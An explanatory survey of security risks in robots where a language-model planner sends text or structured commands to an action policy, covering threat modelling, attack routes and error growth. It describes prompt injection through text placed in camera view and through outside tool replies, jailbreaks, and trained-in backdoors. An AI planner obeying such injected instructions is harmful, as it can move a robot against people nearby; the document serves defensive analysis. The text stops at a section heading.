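# Security of the text commands that pass from language planners to robot action policies

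## How does a sentence become a robot movement?

Robots that take orders in ordinary language usually run several layers of software. At the top, a large model called the planner decides what the robot should do next and writes a short command, such as "pick up the mug". Below it, a second model, the action policy, uses that command and the camera images to produce movements. Many action policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are networks trained first on images and text and then on recorded robot motion to output actions. The lowest layer is the motor controller, conventional software that makes joints and wheels follow the requested motion. The planner's command matters for security because in many designs it is the only information about the user's request that reaches the action policy.

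### One request, from microphone to motor

Suppose someone tells a home robot aloud to bring the blue mug to the table. The request changes form four times before it reaches the motors.

| Stage | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recogniser | Sound from the microphone | "bring the blue mug to the table" |
| Planner | Transcript, camera images | "go to the counter", then "pick up the blue mug", "go to the table", "put the mug on the table" |
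| Action policy | Current subtask, camera images, joint positions | A short burst of targets for arms, grippers and wheels |
| Motor controller | Targets, joint measurements | Power to each motor |

*Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues) describes a system close to this one. A clip-on microphone picks up the user's voice, and Whisper, a speech-recognition model running on a local computer, turns the request into an ordinary string of text.

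The planner is a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also accepts images. It takes the transcript and the current camera images and writes one subtask, without listing later ones in advance. After a second it runs again on new images, and it may well repeat "pick up the blue mug" while the arm is still reaching. A remark from the user, such as "not that one", triggers a new run immediately. The planner can also include a spoken reply in its output. The software plays the reply to the user and removes it from the text before passing the rest on.

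For each command, the action policy returns an action chunk, which is a sequence of actions for the next few moments. Shi and colleagues used a mobile robot with two arms on a wheeled base. Each of its actions consists of 16 numbers: seven for each arm and its gripper, and two for the base. A chunk of twenty such actions would hold 320 numbers, none of which identifies an object such as a mug. As *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) explains, the robot often carries out only the first part of a chunk before the policy computes another.

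According to Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a motor controller then combines the chosen action with feedback from the body, and the motors apply the result. This step doesn't confirm that the mug is in the hand. A gripper can close and miss, and only new observations will show it. The chain is a loop because those observations also return to the planner, which uses the new state to verify success and correct its later steps, according to the security survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026).

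### The split as a formula

Write ℓ for the user's request, o for what the cameras and joint sensors report, g for the subtask and a for the action. The planner μ assigns a probability to each possible subtask, given the request and the image. The policy π assigns a probability to each possible action, given the subtask and the image. The probability of a particular subtask and a particular action together is the product:

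P(g, a | o, ℓ) = μ(g | o, ℓ) × π(a | o, g)

*EDITH* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) and *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (Chen, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describe the same division in nearly the same symbols.

The second factor does not contain the request ℓ, so once the planner has written g, the action policy works from g and the image alone. If the planner writes "pick up the red mug", the policy cannot check that command against the request. *τ0-VLA* (Cai, Cai et al., 2026) says that "the robot may execute the wrong subtask perfectly." The paper is describing ordinary planning errors, but the same is true of a subtask that an attacker has influenced.

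Shi and colleagues have evidence that points the same way. In one comparison they replaced the planner with an expert who typed the commands by hand, and the action policy then carried out its tasks almost without fault. The tasks were clearing tables, making sandwiches and picking groceries, with 20 trials per task. Most failures of the full system therefore came from the choice of command and not from the execution, at least on tasks for which the policy had training data. (Action policies do sometimes stray from the commands they receive, which is a separate problem.)

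Some systems keep more of the request. The π0.7 model of Ai and colleagues takes both the overall task description ℓ and the subtask g. During training, the developers randomly left out parts of this input, so the model also runs when one part is missing. When ℓ is available, the policy can compare g with it, but there is no guarantee that it does.

Splitting the work between a planner and an action policy can help with long tasks. For short ones, a single policy that goes straight from request to motion is often enough. When Cai and colleagues had robots cook tomatoes and eggs, policies that worked directly from the full request tended to add salt repeatedly or leave it out, because salt hardly changes how the pan looks. A planner with a written record of finished steps resolved the ambiguity. The benefit depends on the task, however. When making milk tea, the layered system and the policy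 alone each succeeded in 5 of 10 trials.

### Why the planner runs slowly and the policy fast

Shi and colleagues say they run the planner less often than the action policy because its computation takes longer and quick changes in the scene affect its decisions less. For example, a gripper closing on a mug needs constant correction, but the decision to fetch the mug does not.

Model size adds to the difference in speed between planners and action policies. *Large VLM-based Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison in which OpenVLA, an open action policy with seven billion parameters, makes 3.4 predictions a second on an A100, a data-centre processor. That is slow for contact with a moving object. Cai and colleagues therefore start their planner from a nine-billion-parameter model and their action policy from a two-billion-parameter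 one. Their planner can also spend extra time on a hard choice, which an action policy could not do for every wrist movement. When the planner's confidence is low, it proposes several subtasks, a second model predicts an image of the scene after each one, and a third scores the results before the planner commits.

Planners issue commands on different schedules. Hi Robot's planner runs every second. The planner that Chen and colleagues trained issues a new command after every five control steps. In EDITH, the planner and policy run independently, with a queue between them. The planner processes the last 120 time steps and adds any new subtasks to the queue, and the policy carries out the first one. The policy outputs an estimate of whether the subtask is finished along with each action, and moves to the next subtask once the estimate passes 0.8.

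A command can be out of date by the time the robot acts on it. Gao and colleagues warn of this as an ordinary engineering problem, since a target that was right when the computation began may be wrong when the arm arrives. Timing also constrains security checks. A program that inspects Hi Robot's commands has about a second before the next one comes, whereas a program that inspects actions has to keep pace with the control loop. With a queue, a command that was harmless when it passed inspection may run after somebody has moved the mug or put a hand beside it.

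### Three kinds of handover

**Free text.** In Hi Robot, the planner can write any sentence, and the policy will attempt it. This makes the system flexible and its log easy to read. Anyone with access to the log can see, for example, that the robot was trying to "pick up the blue mug" at a given moment. However, little prevents the planner from sending a bad command. Shi and colleagues also tried GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, as the planner. Their prompt listed commands that the policy could follow and asked the model to choose among them, but nothing enforced the list, and one of the commands it produced was "pick up bermuda triangle".

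Readable commands can also contain little information. Chen and colleagues trained policies to accept commands at many levels of detail, from "put the carrot in the pot" down to "move left", "open gripper" or pixel coordinates in the image. They automatically expanded about 38,000 task labels into nearly two million training commands. Low-level commands helped the robot with objects it could not identify by name. But an inspector needs the image as well as the text to judge such commands, because someone who reads only "move left and close the gripper" cannot tell whether the gripper is closing on a mug or on somebody's finger.

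Some commands now include images as well as text. EDITH attaches a frame from the user's smart glasses to show what "this one" refers to. The π0.7 model can take generated pictures of how the scene should look a moment later, along with labels for speed and quality. In both systems, a check of the text alone would miss part of the command.

**Structured calls and code.** An older approach limits the planner to predefined skills or functions. SayCan, which Google researchers presented in 2022, gave a language model a fixed list of skills. It scored each skill by multiplying the probability the model assigned to it as the next step by its probability of success from the robot's current situation. The robot then performed the skill with the highest score. If the robot were in another room when asked for the mug, "pick up the mug" would rate as a sensible step but one very unlikely to succeed,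 so the robot would go to the counter first. Code as Policies, from the same year, had the language model write short programs that called functions for perception and movement.

Today the message is often a function call in JSON, a text format with named fields. *From Prompt to Physical Action* (2026) describes this call as the bridge between a language model, whose output is probabilistic, and middleware that executes any correctly formatted message. The call for the mug might be `{"skill": "pick", "object": "blue_mug"}`.

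The middleware is commonly ROS 2, open-source software through which robot programs exchange messages of declared types. *OpenRUA* (2026) describes its three types of channel. Topics carry continuous streams, such as sensor readings or velocity commands. Services return a single response to a request, such as the joint angles that would put the gripper at a given spot. Actions accept a goal, report progress and allow cancellation. (These actions are ROS 2 channels, not the *a* in the formula.) In *Spatial and Semantic Reasoning for LLM-Driven Robot Navigation via MCP* (2026), a language model uses a robot's existing navigation software through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of offering tools to such models. Each tool has a schema that declares its input fields, and any compatible client can call it.

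This kind of handover is the easiest for an outsider to check. An ordinary program can reject a skill that is not on the list, an object the robot does not know, or a speed above the limit. People can also follow the commands. In *A Framework for Low-Latency, LLM-driven Multimodal Interaction on the Pepper Robot* (2026), every call appears on the user's screen as a card that opens to show the details. The layers below the commands may also be easier to examine. In *GSR* (2026), conventional software carries out the short commands without a learned policy. It looks up the object's position, computes a path, converts the path to joint values and sends those to a controller, and an engineer can examine the result of each step.

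A command can follow the format and still be wrong for the task. One task in *GSR* was to stack chairs, beginning with the yellow one. Claude 4.5, a general language model, sometimes began with "pick purple chair", which was a valid command for a chair that existed, but the wrong first step. Code is harder to check than a single call, because a program with loops and conditions may do different things depending on the situation at run time. *OpenRUA* allows an even wider range of commands, because its agent uses ROS 2's own command-line tools, which can list a robot's interfaces, publish messages and send goals. The log is still readable, but there is no longer a short list of commands to check it against.

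**Learned vectors.** The third kind of handover uses vectors instead of words. Vectors are the long lists of numbers that neural networks use to represent information internally, and some robots pass them straight from a VLM to a smaller network that generates the motion. Shao and colleagues call such designs dual-system models and include GR00T N1, NVIDIA's model for humanoid robots, among them. Its developers trained both parts together, and that training determined what the vectors mean.

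Shao and colleagues describe such internal processing as "often opaque to external inspection". An outsider can record the numbers and perhaps notice that they differ from earlier ones, but nobody can tell from them whether the robot is about to fetch a mug or a knife. Any check that depends on meaning therefore has to examine either the request or the robot's motion.

Wei, Zhong and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint in *Libra-VLA* and propose a compromise. Their planner outputs coarse movements, each drawn from a small set of directions, and a faster network refines them. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, their system averaged 97.2% success against 93.9% for GR00T N1. The two systems differ in too many ways to credit the handover alone, but the result suggests that making the handover interpretable need not reduce performance. However, people can interpret only the direction of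 a movement from it, not the purpose.

Real systems do not always fit under one heading. According to Shao and colleagues, the π0.5 model from the company Physical Intelligence first predicts a subtask in words and then generates motion. People can read the subtask, but the part of the model that produces the motion also exchanges internal vectors with the part that handles language and images, so a harmless-looking subtask is not all that shapes the movement.

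### Systems in 2026

The layered design has moved into products, including Google's robot models. In the 2025 generation, the planner gave the action model natural-language instructions for each step (Google DeepMind, 2025). *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) announced the current planner on 30 July. This planner hands execution to "any given lower level" VLA or to a navigation interface, which developers declare as a tool for it to call. In one demonstration, it directs Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, to fetch a snack.

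This arrangement combines the first two kinds of handover. The planner outputs a structured call, but when the tool is a VLA, the call presumably contains a sentence. A schema check can confirm that the field holds text, but not that the text describes a sensible action.

The same July release included an action model for whole humanoids and a smaller one that runs on the robot itself (Google DeepMind, 2026). *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a newer action model on 10 November. Outside Google, π0.7 appeared in April and τ0-VLA in August. In both, a learned planner sends text to a learned policy. Researchers also combine models from different developers. EDITH, from the Korean university KAIST, uses a Google model as planner and a version of π0.5 as policy, so neither model's developer had a say over the other model.

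### Four terms for attacks

The handover from planner to policy is a **trust boundary**, a point where data passes from a less trusted part of a system into a more trusted one. The planner takes in speech, camera images and sometimes web pages (ER 2 can call Google Search), while the policy controls the motors. Plain text does not show where it came from. For example, π0.7 accepts subtasks from a learned planner or a person, and "pick up the blue mug" is the same string from either.

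**Prompt injection** means placing hostile instructions in content that a language model reads. It is indirect when the instructions arrive through signs, sounds, sensors or documents rather than the user's request. For example, a note beside the mug would be an indirect injection if the planner's camera captured it and the planner treated it as a command.

A **jailbreak** is a request worded so that a model does what it was trained to refuse. The attacker is usually the person giving the robot its instructions.

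A **backdoor** is hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when a particular trigger is present, so ordinary testing can easily miss it. *From Prompt to Physical Action* examines backdoors in robots that run on structured calls, where only output in the expected format reaches the hardware. This requirement stops garbled commands but lets through harmful ones written in valid JSON.

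## Where can untrusted content enter the chain?

The handover from planner to action policy is one trust boundary among several. Speech, camera images, web pages and network messages all cross a boundary before they can influence a command, and any of them may carry hostile content. To find such entry points, security engineers use a threat model, which is a structured list of the ways someone could attack a system, drawn up from a diagram of its design. Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026), in *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, built one for a robot with a language-model planner. (Their paper is separate from the similarly titled backdoor study, *From Prompt to Physical Action*.)

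### Data flow diagrams and STRIDE

They start with a data flow diagram, a notation from the 1970s with four basic elements. A process transforms data, a data store keeps it, and a data flow carries it from one element to another. An external entity is a person or code outside the designers' control. In the robot that fetches a mug, the program that assembles the planner's prompt is a process, the record of finished steps is a data store, the command is a data flow, and the user is an external entity. Trust boundaries, which appear as dashed or dotted outlines, were added later, according to the security blog Shostack + Friends.

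The analyst then checks the diagram against STRIDE, a list of six threats. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling* pairs each threat with the security property that guards against it.

| Threat | Property at stake | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A stranger logs in as the robot's owner |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone on the network changes "blue mug" to "red mug" |
| Repudiation | Nonrepudiation | A user denies sending a command, and no record can settle the matter |
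| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | An outsider watches the kitchen camera |
| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of requests blocks the owner's |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | A guest account gains the power to change speed limits |

Nagaraja and colleagues consider all six threats for a process, but only tampering, disclosure and denial of service for a data flow, and only spoofing and repudiation for an external entity. They apply this checklist wherever data crosses a trust boundary. To fill it in, they use three public catalogues, which cover ordinary attacks on computers and networks, attacks on machine-learning models, and risks particular to language models, such as prompt injection.

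### The robot and its six crossings

The main parts of the system in the threat model are a ground robot that moves and senses, a nearby computer called the edge server, and a language model in the cloud that does the planning. The edge server collects observations and runs most of the software. It sends the language model a prompt, receives a plan, looks up each step in a library of skills and sends the resulting commands to the robot over a wireless link. This handover is structured, and it uses a skill library where other robots use a learned action policy.

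The edge server and the robot each have their own trust boundary, and the planner is outside both. Nagaraja and colleagues treat the planner as an untrusted adviser whose plans may be unsafe even if nobody has attacked it. In many designs, such as Hi Robot, the planner is trusted more.

Data crosses the boundaries at six points:

1. **User and edge server.** Task instructions go in and status reports come out. A user can enter a direct injection or a jailbreak here, and so can an outsider with stolen login details. An attacker on the network could also alter the status reports, so that the operator does not notice what the robot is doing.
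2. **Edge server and cloud model.** The outgoing prompt combines the task, a description of the scene, the session history and the safety rules in one package, which the provider may keep. The returning plan is the most consequential data flow in the system, in the view of Nagaraja and colleagues, because it becomes physical commands. A plan can have the correct format and still order full speed in a confined space.
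3. **Workspace camera and edge server.** A camera outside the operator's control sends video, which the edge server converts into a scene description for the prompt. An attacker could replace the feed, alter frames or simply place text in view.
4. **Outside services.** These supply information such as maps and weather. Sometimes the edge server calls the service itself. At other times the cloud model calls it while working on a plan, and the edge server sees neither the call nor the reply. Details of the robot's task could also leak out this way.
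5. **Edge server and robot.** Commands travel one way, and status messages and sensor readings travel the other. Someone could record a valid command and replay it when it is no longer safe. Jamming the link may leave a robot without a fail-safe repeating its last action.
6. **Robot and surroundings.** Misleading signs, patterns that fool image recognition, false GPS signals and sound that disturbs motion sensors all enter here. Hardware fitted between a camera and the onboard computer can change images before any software sees them.

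Different specialists study network attacks, adversarial images and prompt injection, but in this system all three kinds of attack can use the same connections. The wireless link can carry a forged command, manipulated sensor data or an accurate picture of hostile text. Encryption and authentication would help against the forged command but would do nothing about the picture, which the real robot sends over the proper connection.

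Repudiation is a problem at every crossing because no component in the modelled system keeps a log that would reveal tampering. After an accident, investigators would not be able to tell whether an operator's instruction, the plan, a sensor or network interference caused it. A readable log of commands does not solve this if an attacker can edit it.

### Three routes from outside to the motors

Nagaraja and colleagues trace three chains through the diagram to show how an attack moves from one crossing to the next. Each chain has some support from published attacks.

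A user can submit a hostile instruction. The edge server combines it with the scene description, session history and safety rules, and sends everything to the cloud model. If the model follows the hostile instruction instead of the rules, it returns an unsafe plan. The edge server then matches the plan's steps to the robot's skills and sends the commands that move the robot.

Each component on this route does its own job correctly. The user interface checks the form of the input but not the intent behind it. The prompt builder assembles what it receives, the next program relays the model's answer, and the dispatcher accepts any plan that is formally valid. No component independently checks whether the plan's meaning is safe, so safety depends entirely on the language model's safety training, which the hostile instruction targets. Nagaraja and colleagues describe the missing check as a semantic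 firewall. An action policy that does not receive the user's request has a similar weakness.

The attack works only if the hostile instruction reaches the planner, the planner produces an unsafe plan, and that plan passes the checks before dispatch. Blocking any one of these steps stops the attack. A check just before dispatch is attractive because it can stop an unsafe plan regardless of how the hostile content entered.

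The check is missing from the system that Nagaraja and colleagues drew, but this doesn't show that all robots lack it. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collects 61 records of published defences, 22 of which cover task planning. Some of these put a separate program between the plan and its execution.

Untrusted content can enter through the workspace camera when someone places text or a specially designed image in view. The edge server adds a description of the scene to the prompt, and the cloud model may treat part of that description as an instruction. The weakness is the translation from picture to language. In a conventional robot, a manipulated image leads to a wrong label, such as a barrier labeled as open floor, which can be dangerous, but here the image can change the whole plan.

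**From an outside tool's reply to the planner.** While planning, the cloud model may consult an outside service whose reply contains hostile instructions. The model uses the reply and returns a plan. The exchange takes place on the provider's computers, so the edge server has no record of it and cannot inspect the reply. Planners with access to outside tools, such as Google's ER 2, are already in products.

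The evidence behind these chains is uneven. For the route from user text, Nagaraja and colleagues cite RoboPAIR and BadRobot, two studies in which jailbroken models caused robots to perform harmful actions. For the other two they cite attacks on multimodal models and language-model applications, not on robots. (Other researchers have since measured injection through a robot's surroundings.)

All three chains run within a single planning cycle, but if hostile content reaches the session memory, the prompt builder may retrieve it for later tasks, even after the attacker has gone.

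### Who the attackers are, and who is left out

The threat model has six classes of adversary:

- someone on or near the network who can read, change or insert traffic;
- an outside service that is malicious or that an attacker has taken over;
- a compromised source of images, including a real camera pointed at a manipulated scene;
- a user who submits hostile instructions, knowingly or not;
- someone with prolonged physical access who can add hardware to the robot;
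- the cloud model itself, since its output may be wrong or under another attacker's influence.

A user can unwittingly upload a file that contains hidden instructions, so confirming the user's identity does not show that the file is safe. Attackers may combine these abilities, but Nagaraja and colleagues assume that no attacker can run privileged code on the system at the start.

*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* instead sorts attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the model's internal weights and the robot's full programming interface. A gray-box attacker might know which language model the robot uses but not how its motor controllers work. A black-box attacker can only talk or type to the robot and observe what happens. A description of an attack needs both schemes, because a houseguest and a remote hacker may know equally little about the model but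 have access to different crossings.

Nagaraja and colleagues exclude poisoned training data and other attacks on the model's supply chain from their analysis, because the robot's operator does not control how the cloud provider trains its model. They also exclude teams of robots, attackers who already have privileged access, physical destruction and the capabilities of nation-states. They concentrate on vision but do not rule out audio in principle.

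Excluding the supply chain, which includes trained-in backdoors, leaves out 16 of the 58 attack records that Liu and colleagues collected. Only four of the 58 involve communication between robots or other agents, although one robot's message can become part of another's command.

### Four kinds of harm

Nagaraja and colleagues set four security objectives, each corresponding to a kind of harm: safe physical behaviour, integrity of the chain from perception to control, confidentiality and availability.

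**Physical danger** is the most obvious. The robot hits someone, damages equipment or enters a restricted area.

An altered task need not involve any dangerous movement. A robot that delivers the wrong medicine may drive slowly, avoid every obstacle and put the bottle down gently, so limits on speed and force would not detect the error.

A stopped robot is harmful when somebody depends on it, so a defence that prevents dangerous movements by never letting the robot move has little practical value. Stopping is also the usual response to suspected danger, which attackers can exploit. Liu and colleagues describe attacks that freeze a robot's actions, and others that trigger its safety behaviour so that it repeatedly refuses or halts.

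**Leaked data** can include camera images, building layouts, credentials and the robot's instructions. The robot may carry on with its task as normal throughout.

Tests that merge these harms into one success rate can mislead. To separate a hijacked plan from a hijacked outcome, Liu and colleagues define two rates over N test tasks:

P-ASR = (number of plans that meet the attacker's goal) / N

E-ASR = (number of final physical states that meet the attacker's goal) / N

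Suppose that 60 of 100 tests produce a hijacked plan but only 15 end as the attacker wanted, so the planning rate is 60% and the execution rate is 15%. The other 45 hijacked plans may have failed because the robot lacked the skill, could not reach the object or stopped to avoid a collision. Reporting only the planning rate overstates the physical risk. But the execution rate alone would hide how often the attacker controlled the planner, and a more capable robot might carry out more of the same plans.

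The same harm can result from an attack or an accident. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a laser-based distance sensor that fails in the same way whether an attacker aims a laser at it or sunlight happens to reflect badly. Traditional definitions class the attack as a security problem and the reflection as a safety problem, but a person in the robot's path needs protection from both.

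### How other surveys divide the robot

There is no standard way to divide these systems into parts. Feng and colleagues use four layers: physical parts, system software and middleware, algorithms and decisions, and cloud services and data. They present this as one useful division among several. For this subject, its drawback is that it doesn't show the handover between the planner and the action policy, because both belong to the algorithm layer.

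The survey *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"; Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws four nested boundaries around the foundation model, the robot, its supporting infrastructure and society. It describes the robot as having separate planning and policy modules, and the policy module works without the user's request.

Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 89 studies and sorted 39 attacks on humanoids and 35 defences into seven layers. From the bottom up, these are the physical body, sensing, data processing, middleware, decision-making, applications and the social interface. This scheme divides the system below the planner much more finely than that of Nagaraja and colleagues, who treat the whole robot as one process. Its social layer reflects the fact that strangers can walk up to a humanoid in a hospital or shop and speak to it. Surve and colleagues found that attacks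 through this layer are well documented but tested defences are scarce. They also found that weaknesses cluster at the interfaces between layers, which agrees with the emphasis on crossings.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that each new ability adds new ways to attack a robot, so their survey, *Safety in Embodied AI*, groups threats by capability, from perception up to robots with memory and tools. *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey by Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), groups attacks by whether they occur during training or during use.

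Liu and colleagues' scheme is the most useful for tracing content to its source. It lists twelve attack surfaces and classifies each attack by the first trust boundary it compromises. If the camera correctly reads a hostile note beside the mug, the first failure is in the planner, which treats text in the scene as a command. The remedy is to track where text came from and what it may influence. If an attacker instead distorts the image with light, the first failure is in the sensor signal, and the remedy is more robust perception. If someone trained the model in advance to react to the note, the attack began in the supply chain.

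The table matches some of these surfaces to the six crossings. A record can count in more than one row, and the match is approximate.

| Where the attack acts | Nearest crossing | Attack records (of 58) | Defence records (of 61) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User instructions | User and edge server | 15 | 8 |
| Memory, retrieved documents, tool replies | Outside services | 2 | 2 |
| Signs and text in the surroundings | Camera; robot and surroundings | 10 | 5 |
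| Sensor signals | Camera; robot and surroundings | 29 | 20 |
| Middleware, networks, cloud services | Edge server and cloud model; edge server and robot | 6 | 2 |
| Actions, code and skill calls | Edge server and robot | 29 | 46 |

Defence research is concentrated at the last point before the robot moves, where a check can catch errors from many sources. However, it may miss a false fact in memory or an altered task that looks safe. The edge server cannot observe the route through an outside tool's reply, which belongs to the category with the fewest records.

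### Possibility and likelihood

These counts measure what researchers have chosen to study, not how often attacks happen, as Liu and colleagues stress. A threat model does not measure attack frequency either. Microsoft's *Threat modeling from the front lines* (2012) explains that STRIDE determines the list of potential threats automatically once the elements of the diagram are known. A stolen password and a device hidden inside the robot's camera cable can therefore each take up one line on that list. Nagaraja and colleagues assign no probabilities to their threats and leave validation on a physical robot to future work.

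*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) ranks threats to a hospital assistant that uses a language model by scoring each threat's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two scores. A life-threatening attack (5) scores 20 if it is likely (4), but only 5 if it is rare (1). Likelihood is judged along the most feasible attack path and depends on how much an attacker must know about hospital procedures and how technically difficult the attack is. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) uses a standard scoring system for software vulnerabilities to compare whole attack paths with and without particular defences. Both methods help to decide what to fix first, but their scores are estimates of how easy an attack would be, not observed frequencies.

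Surve and colleagues rated the security of three humanoid robot models at between 39.9% and 79.5%. In 2025 they knew of no major, publicly documented cyberattack on a humanoid, so they had none to test the ratings against.

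## How does a small error in a command become a wrong movement?

A layered robot can fail often even if each layer rarely does. Suppose the planner chooses the right subtask 97% of the time, and the action policy carries out a subtask correctly 95% of the time. The chance that both get one subtask right is 0.97 × 0.95 = 0.9215, or about 92%. Fetching the mug, wiping the table and putting the cloth away might take eight subtasks, and the chance that all eight go well is 0.9215⁸, or about 52%.

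A perfect planner would raise the share of jobs finished to only 66%, and a perfect policy would raise it to 78%. To finish 90% of jobs, the two layers together would have to get each subtask right about 98.7% of the time.

Success rates also fall on longer tasks. LIBERO, the simulated task set mentioned earlier, has four groups of ten tasks. The tasks in Spatial differ in where the target object is, those in Object in which object to fetch, and those in Goal in what to do within a single scene, while Long contains longer tasks. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues, 2026) reports how nine action policies performed on all four groups before any attack. OpenVLA succeeded in 88.4% of Object trials but only 53.7% of Long ones, and π0-FAST, a relative of π0.5, fell from 96.8% to 60.2%. GR00T-N1 fell by only seven points.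 The long tasks differ from the others in more than length, so these gaps do not measure only the compounding of errors.

### When the multiplication misleads

Multiplying the rates assumes that the outcome at each point is independent of the outcomes at the others. Without that assumption, the overall success rate could be anywhere from 36% to 95%. It is 95% if failures always coincide, for example because the kitchen is sometimes too dark for either layer to work. It is 36% if no two failures ever occur in the same run, since the 16 chances of failure then add up to 64%.

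Subtask failures are also not independent because each subtask starts where the last one ended. Putting a mug down slightly crooked counts as a success, but it makes the next grasp harder than it would be from a benchmark's tidy starting position. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu et al., 2025) explains why this is a particular problem for policies that learn from a fixed set of recordings. One mistake can take the robot into a situation that the recordings do not contain, where further mistakes are more likely, and errors may then accumulate with the square of the task's length.

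If the robot could retry each failed subtask once, with the same odds, its chance of finishing all eight would rise from 52% to about 95%. But the robot has to notice the failure first. *Pixel* (2026), a mobile manipulation system, gives every skill success criteria that the planner can check visually. The failure must also be reversible, which rules out errors such as adding salt to the eggs.

### How a small deviation grows

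Within a subtask, the error is often a gripper moving a few millimetres too far to the left. Puthumanaillam and colleagues derive a "tracking bound", an inequality that limits how far such deviations can carry the robot. They use it to analyse attacks, but the same algebra applies to ordinary errors.

Imagine a reference run that ends with the mug on the table. At step k, let e(k) be the difference between the action the robot takes and the action that the reference controller would take from the same state. Let d(k) be the distance between the robot's state and the state of the reference run at that step. Then

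d(k+1) ≤ α × d(k) + L × e(k)

The existing gap carries over, multiplied by a growth factor α. The new mismatch adds to it, multiplied by L, the sensitivity of the physical state to actions. Both runs start from the same state, so d(0) is zero, and after K steps

d(K) ≤ L × [α^(K−1) × e(0) + α^(K−2) × e(1) + … + e(K−1)]

If the mismatch is 0.01 at each of 20 steps and L is 1, the bound is about 0.57 for a growth factor α of 1.1, 0.20 for an α of 1, and about 0.09 for an α of 0.9. With 40 steps, the bound for an α of 1.1 rises to 4.4. For an α of 0.9, the bound never exceeds 0.1, however long the task.

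An early error also deserves more attention than a late one of the same size, at least in tasks where deviations grow. When α is 1.1, the mismatch at the first step contributes 0.061 to the total, while the mismatch at the last step contributes only 0.01.

The bound also guarantees that the robot's run succeeds if it is smaller than the reference run's margin of success. Suppose the reference run ends inside the region that counts as success, 0.1 from its edge in the same units as the bound. A bound of 0.09 is then small enough to guarantee success. With a bound of 0.57, the robot may still succeed, but there is no guarantee.

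This bound describes the worst case and is not a forecast. The growth factor is the sum of two parts: how far apart two different states end up under the same action, and L times how strongly the reference controller reacts to a change of state. Both parts are magnitudes, so the factor is no lower when the controller's reaction steers the gripper back towards the mug. The bound also suits contact poorly, because the proof assumes that a slightly different action has a slightly different result, whereas a gripper that is a few millimetres off may miss the mug's handle altogether.

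### Other words for the same task

Even a correct command can cause a wrong movement if its wording is unfamiliar to the policy. For example, the planner might write "grab the mug" when the policy's training data always used "pick up the mug". This is a practical concern for systems such as EDITH, whose planner and policy come from different developers.

LIBERO-Para tests the effect of rewording commands. It has 4,092 cases, of which 870 reword the action, 259 reword the reference to an object and 2,963 do both (*Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2026). *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) ran six released models on it. Each model averaged between 96.5% and 98.1% with the original LIBERO wording, but between 51.2% and 82.2% on LIBERO-Para. π0.5 fell from 96.5% to 71.3%. Wang and colleagues regard only three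 of their six reproductions as fully faithful to the official procedure, but those three show the same pattern, with scores that differ by 1.4 points on the original wording and by 23.1 on paraphrases.

Scores depend heavily on what counts as a paraphrase. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) compares two other tests. LIBERO-PRO makes small substitutions such as "grab" for "pick up", while LIBERO-Plus may describe a plate as "the flat surface used for holding food". Wang and colleagues found that the six models averaged 84.3% on the language part of LIBERO-Plus and 70.9% on LIBERO-Para. The models' ranking also changed, with Cosmos Policy dropping from second to fifth.

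A high score on reworded commands can also mean that the policy ignores the command. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that models tend to ignore instructions completely. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports that outputs stayed the same when the instruction was corrupted or replaced with meaningless text.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, separated the two explanations by giving policies a fluent instruction for the wrong task. If the robot still completes the original task, it did not need the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT, a faster and more accurate version of OpenVLA, fetched the original object in 96% of Object trials when the instruction named the wrong one. On Goal, where only the instruction identifies the task, it never completed the original task when given the wrong instruction. Whether a policy ignores language depends on the scene as well as the model,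 and a benchmark average hides this difference.

Paraphrases lowered these policies' success only where success depended on the instruction. On Goal, one paraphrase lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success by 10.4 points and π0.5's by 7.2. The original OpenVLA, which relied on the instruction everywhere, fell from 85.6% to 47.6% success on Spatial. Replacing individual words lowered its success there by 14.8 points, typing errors and changed capitals by 28.8, and restructured sentences by 48.0. Transcription mistakes also produce odd wording. Li and colleagues kept every object reference intact, which may be why their paraphrases lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success much less than LIBERO-Para's did, at about 33 points.

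Li and colleagues gave OpenVLA three paraphrases of the command at each step and used the action closest to the other two, but this did not solve the problem. Success was 53.2%, 32.4 points lower than with the original wording. Combining the actions removes random error, but not the error that the paraphrases shared.

About an hour of extra training on varied wording worked much better. Paraphrasing a command no longer lowered the policy's score, while a control model with the same amount of extra training on the original wording still lost 32 points. The retrained policy also did well on phrasings it had never seen. It still failed when given the wrong instruction, so it was still using the text.

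One of the researchers judged that 78 of the 240 paraphrases changed the task, although an automatic judge had passed them. Removing these left the estimated losses within their original margins of error. The tests ran in simulation, and a language model wrote all the paraphrases, so results with people's own wording could differ.

### A few changed letters, a different outcome

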